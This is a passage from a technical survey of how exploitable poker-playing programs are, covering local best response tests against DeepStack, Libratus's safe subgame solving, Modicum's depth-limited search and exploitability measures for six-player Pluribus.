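| Fold or call | Fold or call | 407 to 721 | −428 ± 87 |
| Check or call only | Fold, call, pot, all-in | 2,597 to 4,020 | −383 ± 219 |
| Check or call only | Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | 3,302 to 4,675 | −775 ± 255 |
| Call before the flop; 56 bet sizes on the flop | Fold or call | 847 to 1,227 | −602 ± 214 |

LBR lost in every setting, by more than the margin of error. In the third setting, it lost about as much as a player who folds every hand, which is 750 mbb/h.

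The second and third rows are the best evidence that DeepStack had fixed the translation problem. Giving LBR 56 bet sizes had turned its loss to Full Cards into a large win. Against DeepStack, the same change made LBR's result 392 mbb/h worse, slightly more than the margins of error can explain. The extra sizes apparently gave LBR more ways to miscalculate a bet's value and no large weaknesses to exploit.

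The paper's main table lists DeepStack at 0, with a footnote explaining that LBR found no positive lower bound. Exploitability cannot be negative, so a lower bound of −383 adds no information. Readers can easily mistake the 0 for a measurement of DeepStack's exploitability, especially since it appears in the same column as 4,675 for Hyperborean and 3,302 for Act1.

Moravčík and colleagues were most interested in the flop setting. DeepStack solves to the end of the hand on the turn and river, but on the flop it relies on a network's estimates for everything after the current round. If those estimates were badly wrong, DeepStack would probably misplay the flop, and an attacker with 56 bet sizes there might profit. LBR lost 602 mbb/h in this setting.

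DeepStack's play before the flop depends on the flop network, which had the larger error on new situations. LBR never raised before the flop in any of the four settings, so how DeepStack handles unusual raises there is untested.

The researchers also varied the bets that DeepStack considered for its own next action. In these tests, LBR could bet the pot or go all in on the turn and river, the setting that had done best against the standard version of DeepStack.

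| DeepStack's own options, besides folding and calling | LBR's winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Pot, all-in | −479 ± 216 |
| Standard list | −383 ± 219 |
| Half pot, pot, 1.5 times the pot, twice the pot, all-in | −406 ± 218 |

The differences are well within the margins of error, which are wide because each test covered only 10,000 hands. Moravčík and colleagues conclude that DeepStack can be hard to exploit even when it chooses from very few bets. But LBR could make only pot-sized and all-in bets, which were on all three lists, so the test doesn't show whether a shorter list would have made DeepStack more vulnerable to unusual bet sizes.

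### Less exploitable, or harder to attack?

Moravčík and colleagues leave open whether DeepStack is much less exploitable than earlier programs or whether an attacker needs to look further ahead than LBR to find its weaknesses. Both could be true, since a program with an exploitability of 300 mbb/h would be a tenth as exploitable as Act1 and could still beat LBR easily.

The explanations predict different results for a stronger attacker, such as one that searches several actions ahead or learns from millions of practice hands. If DeepStack is close to equilibrium, such an attacker would go from losing to winning a little, and more computing power would not help it win more. It would also do about equally well with any set of bet sizes. If DeepStack has large hidden flaws, the attacker would keep winning more as it searched deeper or trained longer. Its winnings would probably depend on particular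 bets and come mostly from the early rounds, where DeepStack relies on its networks.

LBR's results against other programs support the first explanation. LBR found two kinds of flaw in those programs, betting with the wrong hands and mishandling unusual bet sizes, and each was worth thousands of mbb/h. If DeepStack had flaws of either kind on that scale on the turn or river, LBR should have found them.

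LBR could easily miss smaller flaws. With pot-sized and all-in bets, it did 626 mbb/h worse against Full Cards than an exact best response that used the same bets. LBR lost 383 mbb/h to DeepStack, so if it fell equally short there, DeepStack's exploitability would be about 240 mbb/h. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how far short LBR fell against DeepStack, and the stacks in the Full Cards game were half as deep.

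Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, studied this weakness in Leduc hold'em. They ran LBR against strategies from early in a CFR run. After 34 iterations, the strategy was still exploitable, but LBR could no longer win, and its results got worse as the strategy improved.

Their own attacker assumes perfect play beyond where its search stops, so it doesn't overvalue weak hands as LBR does. With an accurate value function, it never earns less than the game value. But even this attacker sometimes did worse when it searched deeper, because it took an early profit and missed a larger one later in the hand. So if a single deeper search failed against DeepStack, that would not settle how exploitable DeepStack is either.

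Another result suggests that beating LBR is not especially difficult. In *OpenHoldem*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a no-limit program in three days on one server. The program does no search during play and has no guarantee like Theorem 1, yet LBR lost to it by 335.82 mbb/h over 40,000 hands. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of low exploitability but note that it doesn't prove the program flawless. LBR nevertheless remains a standard test, and *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) describes it as a commonly used lower bound in Texas hold'em.

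DeepStack is probably far less exploitable than the competition bots, but it could still be exploitable for several hundred mbb/h. Its large win over professionals doesn't rule this out, since Polaris also beat specialists while using strategies exploitable for more than 200 mbb/h.

A search found no later attempts to exploit the no-limit DeepStack. One obstacle is that, as Li and colleagues point out, its builders never released the no-limit code or trained networks, only a teaching version for Leduc hold'em. The builders did publish the hands that DeepStack played against professionals and LBR, but an attacker like LBR also needs to know how DeepStack would have played every hand it might have held, which those records don't include. Other researchers have had to build their own versions of DeepStack, with different networks and training data, so results against those versions don't measure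 how exploitable the original is.

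## Libratus and Modicum, 2017–2018: what was measured and what was not

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em by 147 mbb/h in January 2017. Like DeepStack, it computes new strategies during a hand, but usually not until the turn. Brown and Sandholm measured how exploitable their solving methods are in versions of hold'em short enough for an exact calculation. Their papers report no such measurement for Libratus itself.

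### The three parts of Libratus

The first part is the blueprint, a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game, computed in advance with a sampling version of CFR. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes the blueprint as very detailed in the first two rounds, where it includes many bet sizes and treats every hand separately. On the turn, it sorts the 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups, or about 22 hands per group. On the river, it sorts 2.4 billion hands into 1.25 million groups, or about 1,900 per group. Libratus plays the blueprint only before the flop and on the flop. After that, it uses the blueprint to estimate what each hand is worth.

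Libratus switches to nested subgame solving on the turn, or earlier if no more betting is possible. A subgame is everything that can still happen after a particular sequence of bets and public cards. Libratus solves the subgame treating every possible hand separately, then solves again each time the opponent bets. In each hand played, it also scales all its bet sizes up or down by a random amount of up to 8%, so that opponents have to keep adjusting.

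The third part, the self-improver, added to the blueprint overnight. In the first two rounds, Libratus still treated a bet size missing from the blueprint as a nearby size that was in it, so opponents could look for gaps between the sizes. After each day of the match, the self-improver chose three first-round bet sizes, favoring those that the professionals had used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It computed a response to each and added it to the blueprint if the calculation had converged by morning. By the end of the match, Libratus was using these additions in about half its hands.

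### Safe and unsafe solving

Unsafe solving assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, while safe solving, like DeepStack's, limits what the opponent can earn with each hand. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) compare several ways to set and use these limits, and illustrate them with a game called Coin Toss.

A coin lands heads or tails, and only its owner sees which. The owner can sell it, earning 0.50 for heads and −0.50 for tails, or play. If the owner plays, a guesser names a side or forfeits. The owner loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong or the guesser forfeits. The owner averages 0 by always selling. If the guesser names heads a quarter of the time and tails otherwise, playing earns the owner exactly as much as selling, so the value of the game is 0.

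Suppose in the blueprint, the owner plays three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The guesser names heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits. The table shows what the owner can earn when the guesser switches to the strategy each method produces. Since the game value is 0, the last column is the guesser's exploitability.

| Guesser's method | Chance of guessing heads | Owner's earnings from playing heads | Owner's earnings from playing tails | Owner's best average |
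|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Equilibrium values as limits | 1/4 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

In the blueprint, 60% of the coins the owner plays are heads, so unsafe solving always guesses heads. An owner who knows this sells the coin when it lands heads and plays when it lands tails, which earns more than any strategy could against the blueprint.

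Resolve, the simplest safe method, uses what the owner could earn against the blueprint, 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails, as limits. It accepts any strategy that keeps the owner's earnings within them. The blueprint itself meets this condition, so Resolve may not improve on it. Maxmargin looks for the strategy that keeps the owner's earnings as far below both limits as possible.

Reach-Maxmargin also accounts for what the owner gave up by playing. An owner with heads could have sold it for 0.50, so the guesser can let heads earn up to 0.50 without making it more profitable to play than to sell. The guesser can then defend better against tails. In poker, the seven of hearts and two of spades are so weak that a player should fold them immediately. An opponent who still holds them on the turn has already made a mistake, so Libratus can let that hand earn slightly more there and defend better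 against more likely hands.

The last row uses the owner's equilibrium values as limits, which forces the guesser to play perfectly. A poker program doesn't have these values, but it can estimate them from its abstraction. In one version of hold'em that ends after the flop, Brown and Sandholm tried an abstraction 0.02% the size of the full game. A best response beat its strategies by 112 mbb/h in one seat and 21 in the other. Yet the abstraction gave an estimate of 35 mbb/h for the better seat's advantage, close to the true value of 37. An abstraction can therefore produce a poor strategy and still give good estimates of what situations are worth.

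Using estimates gives up the guarantee that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. A weaker guarantee replaces it. Let σ* be the least exploitable strategy that changes the blueprint only inside the subgames, and let Δ be the largest error in any estimated value. Brown and Sandholm prove that Maxmargin with estimated limits then has

exploitability ≤ exploitability of σ* + 2Δ

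The error counts twice. Some estimates may be too low by Δ, so even σ* may exceed a limit by that much, and the solver may have to exceed it too. Other estimates may be too high by Δ, so an opponent could gain another Δ there.

Because the limits are estimates, enforcing them strictly can also rule out a much better strategy. Suppose the limits for two opposing hands are 1 and 10. One strategy holds the hands to 0.99 and 9.99, while another holds them to 1.01 and 0. A strict solver chooses the first, even though the second exceeds one limit by only 0.01 and is 10 below the other. Brown and Sandholm therefore tried treating each limit as a random number around its estimate, so that the solver would accept a tiny violation in exchange for a large gain.

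### Exact exploitability in shorter games

Brown and Sandholm tested these methods in flop hold'em, which ends after the betting on the flop, and turn hold'em, which ends after the betting on the turn. Both players could use only two bet sizes, so off-menu bets were impossible. The starting strategies grouped hands only in the final round, which has about 1.3 million possible hands in flop hold'em and 55 million in turn hold'em. When that round began, the program solved it once, without grouping hands.

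The table gives exploitability in mbb/h for the larger of two versions of flop hold'em and for turn hold'em, with different numbers of groups in the starting strategy. "Estimated" means Resolve used estimated limits, and "uncertain" means it treated them as random. In the rows marked "full slack", every subgame could use all the slack from an opponent's earlier mistake, although the theory requires the subgames to share it.

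| Method | Flop, 200 groups | Flop, 2,000 | Flop, 30,000 | Turn, 200 groups | Turn, 2,000 | Turn, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting strategy | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 130.4 | 86.0 | 79.3 |
| Resolve | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 454.9 | 321.5 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 427.6 | 299.6 | 234.4 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 424.4 | 298.3 | 233.5 |
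| Reach-Maxmargin, full slack | 130.3 | 66.8 | 16.4 | 333.4 | 229.4 | 175.5 |
| Estimated | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 | 120.6 | 89.4 | 76.4 |
| Estimated, uncertain | 49.6 | 39.0 | 10.5 | 119.4 | 87.8 | 74.4 |
| Reach, estimated, uncertain | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 116.8 | 85.8 | 72.6 |
| Reach, estimated, uncertain, full slack | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 | 113.3 | 83.2 | 70.7 |

Every safe method improved on the starting strategy, and most of the improvement came from using estimated limits. Reach-Maxmargin lowered exploitability by about a third in turn hold'em with 20,000 groups, and the best method lowered it by four-fifths.

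In five of the six columns, unsafe solving beat Resolve and both forms of Maxmargin by a wide margin, and was the best method or close to it. In the smaller version of flop hold'em, it had the lowest exploitability of any method with 2,000 and 30,000 groups. In the larger version with 30,000 groups, however, it raised exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8. With 2,000 groups, it lowered exploitability to 38.2, even though the starting strategy was much worse. Brown and Sandholm take this as a sign of how variable the method is, but don't identify the cause.

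Two papers report exploitability figures for the smaller flop game that differ by a factor of ten. With 30,000 groups, the 2017 paper gives 9.13 mbb/h for the starting strategy, 0.55 after unsafe solving and 2.26 after safe solving, while the Libratus paper gives 91.3, 5.51 and 22.6. The methods rank the same in both papers, but the lower figures are more plausible because the starting strategy's exploitability fell from 88.7 with 200 groups to 37.4 with 2,000.

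Ignoring the rules for sharing slack lowered exploitability in every column of the table, but it can also raise exploitability. In another test in flop hold'em, exploitability was lowest when Brown and Sandholm multiplied the slack by about 1,000. When they multiplied it by 100,000, exploitability was higher than with no slack.

### Solving again instead of translating

When the opponent makes an off-menu bet, nested solving adds that bet to the game and solves what follows, much as DeepStack does. The solver looks for a response that gives each hand the opponent could hold no more than the estimated value of its best option on the menu, so that the opponent is no better off for choosing an unusual size. If the opponent makes another off-menu bet later, the program solves again.

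Brown and Sandholm tested nested solving in a version of flop hold'em with bets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the pot. They allowed one bet before the flop and three on the flop, and did not group any hands. The program's own menu lacked the 0.75 bet, but its opponent could use all three sizes at any point. One form of nested solving starts just after the off-menu bet. The other starts just before it and recomputes the opponent's whole decision, which takes more computation. Unsafe solving needs the second form, because the program can't infer which hands would make a bet from a strategy that never includes it.

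| Response to the off-menu bet | Solving starts | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation (pseudo-harmonic mapping) | – | 1,465 |
| Resolve | After the bet | 150.2 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | Before the bet | 149.2 |
| Unsafe | Before the bet | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin | After the bet | 122.0 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | After the bet | 119.1 |

Leaving one bet size off the menu, halfway between two that were on it, made translation exploitable for almost twice what a player loses by folding every hand in ordinary no-limit hold'em. Like LBR's large win against Full Cards, this result shows that a program using translation with a short menu can lose very heavily even if it distinguishes every hand.

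Nested solving cut the loss by a factor of about 12. Unsafe solving again did well, slightly beating two of the safe versions. None of the methods brought the loss close to zero. The solver still left the 0.75 bet out of later betting, and its limits were only estimates, which may account for much of the remaining loss.

### Modicum: several possible futures

Libratus solves to the end of the hand, which is too slow in the early rounds. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) introduced Modicum, which can stop searching before the end of the hand and needs only the computing power of a typical laptop.

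They explain the difficulty with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 whenever either player chooses scissors. The equilibrium is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, every choice earns 0 on average. A program that looks one move ahead and uses these values therefore rates all three choices equally, and it can't determine the correct mix from them.

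When its search stops, Modicum lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game. In this example, the choices could be always rock, always paper and always scissors. If the program plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, it earns an average of p − 2s against rock, 2s − r against paper and 2r − 2p against scissors. The opponent will choose whichever is worst for the program, so the program does best by making all three equal to zero. That requires r = p = 2s, so it plays rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

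Brown and colleagues prove that this method finds an equilibrium strategy if the opponent can choose among every possible strategy and the program knows the values that each would produce at equilibrium. Modicum instead uses a short list of strategies and estimates their values from a blueprint. At the end of the pre-flop round, the opponent has ten choices. The builders generated these by repeatedly adding a good response to the program's latest strategy. At the end of the flop round, the opponent has four choices: the blueprint and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. The opponent can choose differently in each situation, so a short list still allows a huge number of combined strategies.

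The team measured exploitability only in flop hold'em, and only for the response to one bet. The opponent opened with a bet of 0.75 times the pot, while the program's menu had bets of 0.5 and 1 times the pot. The program searched to the end of the first round, then used safe solving after the flop. With only one continuation strategy, it was more exploitable than when it used translation. With more strategies it was much less exploitable than with translation, and with 16 it did nearly as well as if the bet had been on its menu from the start. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the figures. Solving to the end of the game would have done slightly better, but the subgame would have been about 10,000 times larger.

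In full no-limit hold'em, Brown and colleagues tested Modicum only in matches. It beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 ± 5 mbb/h and Slumbot by 11 ± 9 mbb/h. With a single continuation strategy, it lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 8 mbb/h. They infer from their flop hold'em experiment that Modicum is "likely far less exploitable" than both opponents. That is plausible, since neither opponent solved anything during play, but the program measured in that experiment differed from Modicum in important ways.

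Modicum uses unsafe solving in the first two rounds and when it first reaches the turn. It takes the values at the end of its search from the most similar betting sequence in its blueprint, which sorts hands into 30,000 groups per round after the flop. Modicum responds to the real bet but still relies on a kind of translation to estimate the value of later play. Brown and colleagues describe it as not vulnerable to off-menu bets in the first two rounds, but their experiment cannot establish this.

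### No attack on the full programs

Neither paper on Libratus reports a result for LBR or any other exploiting opponent against the complete program. The tests in full no-limit hold'em were matches, including a series against Baby Tartanian8. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/h, and the full program won by 63 ± 28. When nested solving used only bet sizes in Baby Tartanian8's abstraction, Libratus still won by 59 ± 28, so its win did not depend on how its opponent translated unfamiliar bet sizes. These results show that solving improved Libratus's play against one fixed opponent, but they don't put an upper limit on how much a best response could win from Libratus.

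Several things would have made an attack difficult:

- **Access.** Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because people play the game for money, and published pseudocode instead. They also licensed the technology exclusively to a company, Strategic Machine. As with DeepStack, records of the match don't contain the probabilities that LBR needs.
- **Computing cost.** Each game ran on 50 nodes of a supercomputer, and Libratus took an average of 13 seconds per hand. With 56 bet sizes, LBR can multiply the time by about 57. A test of 10,000 hands, as in DeepStack's case, could therefore have occupied those 50 nodes for nearly three months.
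- **Nightly changes.** Testers could have frozen a copy of Libratus, but their result would have applied only to that night's version.

Attacking Modicum would have taken much less computation than attacking Libratus, since Modicum needs about 20 seconds per hand on a four-core processor. The paper on Modicum reports no such test either.

### How far the small-game figures carry over

Of the measured games, turn hold'em is the closest to Libratus's design, because in both the program keeps every hand separate in the first two rounds and starts solving on the turn. The best method that followed the rules for sharing slack left an exploitability of 72.6 mbb/h, but this is not a reasonable estimate for Libratus. The turn groups in that experiment held about 2,800 hands each, compared with 22 in Libratus's blueprint, so Libratus probably had better estimates of what hands were worth on the turn.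 But the full game has another round of betting, larger pots and many more bet sizes. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more.

The theorem doesn't establish how exploitable Libratus is, because it only compares Libratus with σ*, the best strategy that keeps the blueprint's play in the early rounds. If that play is badly flawed, σ* is highly exploitable too. The papers also don't report the error Δ for the full game. Libratus used unsafe solving when it first reached the turn, because safe solving there would have required about 50 times as much storage for the blueprint. In turn hold'em, this choice increased exploitability by only about 7 mbb/h, but the failure of unsafe solving in flop hold'em shows that the increase can be far larger.

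Off-menu bets in the first two rounds are probably the best place to attack. Libratus translated these bets into sizes on its menu, then took both players' ranges from the translated line when it reached the turn. An opponent could therefore make an unusual raise before the flop and cause Libratus to misestimate which hands to expect. None of the experiments tested this translation, because those that grouped hands did not allow off-menu bets, and the one that allowed them answered every one by solving.

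The loss from this was probably far below the 1,465 mbb/h in the small game, because Libratus had many more bet sizes and the self-improver kept adding more. But the self-improver could close fewer than 60 gaps during the 20-day match, and only where the professionals had already bet. An automated attacker could test dozens of bet sizes at every decision.

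## Pluribus, 2019: exploitability with six players

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit hold'em with stacks of 100 big blinds. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that it beat professionals but gives no figure for its exploitability. With more than two players, it isn't obvious what such a figure should measure, because playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average.

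### What an equilibrium no longer guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. If each player independently computes an equilibrium and plays their strategy from it, the two strategies still form an equilibrium, and neither player loses on average if they alternate seats.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) show how this can fail with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Suppose three players stand on a clock face, and each scores the distance in hours to the nearest other player. Standing at 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, because each scores 4 and anyone who moves gets closer to somebody. So is any other even spacing, such as 1, 5 and 9. If each player picks a different equilibrium, they could end up at 11, 12 and 1, where everyone scores 1. The player at 12 could score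 5 by moving to 6, and either of the others could score 5.5 by moving to the far side.

The total score in the ring game varies, whereas winnings in poker always add up to zero, apart from any fee to the house. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives an example with a fixed total, a game called Offense-Defense. Player A relaxes or defends, while B and C each attack either A or the other. An attack on A takes 1 from A if A relaxes and nothing if A defends. An attack on B or C takes 1 from the victim only if the victim is attacking A. The table gives the results when A relaxes.

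| B attacks | C attacks | A's result | B's result | C's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | A | −2 | 1 | 1 |

The top row is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by changing strategy alone. But B's result depends only on what C does, so B loses nothing by attacking A, and the same is true of C. They can therefore take 2 from A without any agreement between them. A could have guaranteed 0 by defending, but the equilibrium doesn't require A to defend.

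### Three quantities to measure

One player's deviation gain is the most that player can win by changing strategy while everyone else's stays fixed. If σ is the list of all players' strategies and σ₋ᵢ is the list without player i's, the largest deviation gain at the table is

ε(σ) = maxᵢ max<sub>s</sub> [ uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ]

*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) calls this exploitability, and *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) calls it the best-response gap. It describes the whole table rather than a single player, and is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. For Pluribus, researchers could put one attacker at a table with five copies of the program and rotate the seats. The attacker's expected winnings would be a lower bound on the gap. If the attacker won 100 mbb/h, each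 copy would lose an average of 20 mbb/h.

An exploiter could also control all five other seats, with each seat seeing only its own cards. MacQueen and Wright define a player's vulnerability as the most its result can drop against such opponents. In Offense-Defense, A's vulnerability is 2 even though no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

A coalition can do more, because its members can share their cards. Before the flop, an opponent who sees only their own two cards can narrow Pluribus's hand to 1,225 possibilities. Five opponents who pool their ten cards can narrow it to 861, and they can also coordinate their raises. The loss to a coalition is at least as large as the vulnerability, because the members can ignore the shared information. The vulnerability is on average at least a fifth of the deviation gain, because the exploiter could play four of its five seats as Pluribus would.

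All three quantities equal ordinary exploitability when two players alternate seats, but they can differ widely with six players. For scale, a player who folds every hand at a six-player table loses 1.5 big blinds every six hands, or 250 mbb/h.

Brown and Sandholm's matches offer little evidence about coalitions. They asked the professionals not to collude, and when five copies of Pluribus faced one human, the copies had no information about who their opponents were, so they could not collude on purpose.

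### How Pluribus chooses its actions

Pluribus starts from a blueprint, which Brown and Sandholm computed by self-play with a sampling version of CFR. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server, or about $144 at cloud prices. The blueprint treats every hand separately before the flop but sorts hands into only 200 groups on each later round. On the river, each group covers about 12 million distinct situations, compared with about 1,900 in Libratus's blueprint.

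Pluribus therefore plays mainly from the blueprint before the flop and always searches after it. Each search begins at the start of the current betting round, with an estimate of every player's range. It keeps all hands separate in the current round and sorts them into 500 groups in each later round. If an opponent makes a bet that the search left out, Pluribus adds the bet and searches again from the same starting point. The new search doesn't change the actions Pluribus has already taken with its actual hand, but it allows that opponents may have been playing differently since the round began.

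If more than two players reach the flop, Pluribus stops its search on that round at the turn card or after the second raise, whichever comes first. The search then lets each player choose one of four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or a version of it biased toward folding, calling or raising. Each biased version multiplies the favored action's probability by five and then rescales the probabilities to total 100%. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, the fold-biased version folds about 56% of the time. Modicum gave this choice only to the opponent, which made the program too defensive, so Pluribus gives it to itself as well. On the turn and river, and on the flop with two players, Pluribus searches to the end of the hand.

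Several parts of this design could make Pluribus exploitable:

- **Translation before the flop.** Pluribus searches in this round only if a raise is more than one big blind away from every size in the blueprint and at most four players remain. Otherwise, it uses the pseudo-harmonic mapping to translate off-menu raises. An attacker could look for raises that it translates badly, especially while five or six players are still in the hand.
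- **Unsafe search.** Pluribus assumes that opponents have followed the strategy it computed for them, which is risky even with two players. Brown and Sandholm argue that starting the search just after new public cards appear usually keeps exploitability low, but in their own flop hold'em tests, such a search once raised it almost tenfold.
- **Playing the last iteration.** Pluribus acts on the final strategy its search produces, not the average over all iterations. This avoids bad actions that linger in the average, but Brown and Sandholm say it could increase exploitability. They consider the final strategy too unpredictable for anyone to exploit in practice. That is plausible for an opponent who can't see the program's random choices, but they report no test of it.

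### What Brown and Sandholm claimed

Brown and Sandholm's stated goal for Pluribus was to consistently beat human experts. They do not claim that it plays or approximates a Nash equilibrium. They say that its algorithms are not guaranteed to reach one with more than two players, and they question whether playing one would be wise.

With six players, CFR still guarantees that over a long run of self-play, each player does about as well as the best single fixed strategy would have done against the same sequence of opponents. It also eventually stops using actions that are always worse than some alternative.

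These guarantees apply to the players' strategies during training, when those strategies can depend on one another. MacQueen and Wright compare this to drivers who coordinate by watching the same traffic light. When a program plays its average strategy against opponents it didn't train with, that coordination is lost. Even if every player uses a strategy from the same training run, the result may not be an equilibrium.

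### No published best-response test

A search found no published test of Pluribus against an opponent built to exploit it. Two of the main attacks on heads-up programs don't transfer directly. *Approximate Exploitability* covers learned best responses only in two-player zero-sum games, and LBR considers how one opponent will respond to a bet, but at a six-player table several players may respond in turn.

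Computing power would probably not be the main obstacle. When Pluribus searches, it computes a strategy for every pair of cards it could hold, which is what Lisý and Bowling's method requires. It takes an average of about 20 seconds to play a hand on a 28-core machine. If testing 56 bet sizes multiplied the time by 57, as in heads-up play, 10,000 hands would take about 130 days on one machine, or less than two days on 100.

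The larger obstacle is access to the program. As with Libratus, Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode but not the code. They also moved on to other problems, and Brown told Scientific American, in *Humans Fold*, that the team would "close the books on poker".

Pluribus's developers published 10,000 hands from the experiment with five humans and one copy of Pluribus. Like DeepStack's published hands, these don't contain the probabilities that LBR needs. A researcher could use the hands to build an imitation of Pluribus and train an attacker against it, but would still need Pluribus itself to measure a lower bound on its exploitability.

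Researchers have used the hands for other purposes. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) uses them to test a file format. In *Rational AI*, Haaf, Singh and colleagues (2021) examined whether players folded more or less before the flop after winning or losing the previous hand. They concluded that Pluribus became more risk-averse after both. Pluribus was probably not reacting to the results, since it plays a fixed strategy that does not adapt to its opponents. The pattern may arise because wins and losses are more common in some seats, and a player's seat in one hand determines their seat in the next. The study doesn't estimate how much a best response would win.

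### Deviation gains in small poker games

In much smaller games, researchers can calculate exactly how much a player could gain by deviating. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a four-card deck, and there is one round of betting. Ganzfried's *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) cites earlier work in which no player could gain more than 0.0045 antes per hand by deviating from the strategies CFR computed. The paper's own exact solver reduced this maximum to 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ antes in under 2.5 seconds.

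Adding one card to the deck makes the game much harder, and Ganzfried knows of no exact algorithm that can solve it. In this version, CFR did extremely well for several hundred iterations and then became significantly worse, so longer self-play does not always bring strategies closer to equilibrium. With a new method that directly reduces the sum of the players' gains from deviating, the largest gain was 0.0016. Starting this method from strategies found by fictitious play, in which players repeatedly best-respond to one another's average strategies, reduced the largest gain to well below 0.0001.

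Leduc hold'em is a harder test because it has a second betting round. Abou Risk and Szafron's *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents* (2010) reported that CFR left a deviation gain of 0.130 in the three-player version. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) cited this as evidence that CFR does not converge to equilibrium in that game. MacQueen and Wright obtained much lower gains, at most 0.017 with CFR and 0.013 with CFR+.

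MacQueen and Wright also studied vulnerability. They treat a multiplayer game as approximately a collection of two-player games, one for each pair. Let δ be the largest error in this approximation, and let γ be the most that a player could gain by deviating in any one of the pairwise games. With n players, they prove that

vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

Offense-Defense splits exactly into two-player games, so δ is 0. If only the game between A and B counted, B could gain 1 by attacking A, so γ is 1. The bound is therefore 2, which equals the amount A can lose.

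For strategies that CFR+ found in three-player Leduc hold'em, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which gives a bound of about 0.026. The bound was on average 2.5 times the measured vulnerability. These figures cover only opponents that were also trained with CFR+. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players of multiplayer hold'em also stay in a part of the game where the bound is small, but the full game is too large to check.

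These results suggest that adding a third player doesn't by itself make self-play strategies easy to exploit. But they are weak evidence about Pluribus, because the small games didn't require its limited searches, or the card groups and short lists of bet sizes that made heads-up programs so exploitable.

### Re-solving against several opponents

In heads-up play, safe solving limits what the opponent can earn, which also limits what the program can lose. With two opponents, limiting what one earns does not limit the program's loss, because the other can earn more. Li and Huang give an example in which all three players start with a result of 0. Player A then adopts a new strategy that wins 1 from B and loses 1 to C, so A still has 0. B earns no more than before, so checking B's earnings would not reveal a problem. But B can now change strategy to avoid the loss, which leaves A with −1. The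 best-response gap has risen from 0 to 1, and only a check on C's earnings would have revealed the problem.

Li and Huang prove a limit on how much the gap can rise when one player replaces its blueprint strategy in a subgame:

new gap ≤ old gap + A + ε + ΣM + Θ

A is the most the player could gain in the subgame against the blueprint, and ε is how far the new strategy falls short of that gain. ΣM is the sum of what each opponent could earn above its blueprint value by best-responding in the subgame. Θ is a limit on how much the players' total winnings can change, and is zero in poker without a house fee. The bound includes A because the player's gain comes from the opponents, who may then have more to gain by deviating.

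Three ways of choosing the new strategy were tested in small games. The table gives the share of new strategies that raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes.

| Game | Best response to the blueprint | Standard two-player safe method | Same method, using all players' ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 3 players | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Kuhn, 3 players | 80% | 29% | 20% |
| Kuhn, 4 players | 100% | 57% | 43% |
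| Kuhn, 5 players | 56% | 0% | 11% |
| Kuhn, 6 players | 100% | 36% | 36% |

The last column weights situations by every player's range, as Pluribus does, but it does not test Pluribus's own search. The figures for four to six players are imprecise because each is based on only about nine new strategies. Still, they show that a method designed to be safe with two players can often make the gap larger with more players.

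Li and Huang then used a tighter version of their bound as a check, keeping the blueprint whenever the possible increase exceeded 0.02. The check rejected every harmful strategy. With the standard method, it accepted 86% of the new strategies in Leduc hold'em and 41% in three-player Kuhn poker. In six-player Kuhn poker, the check took a median of 27 seconds, while solving the subgame took 170 minutes.

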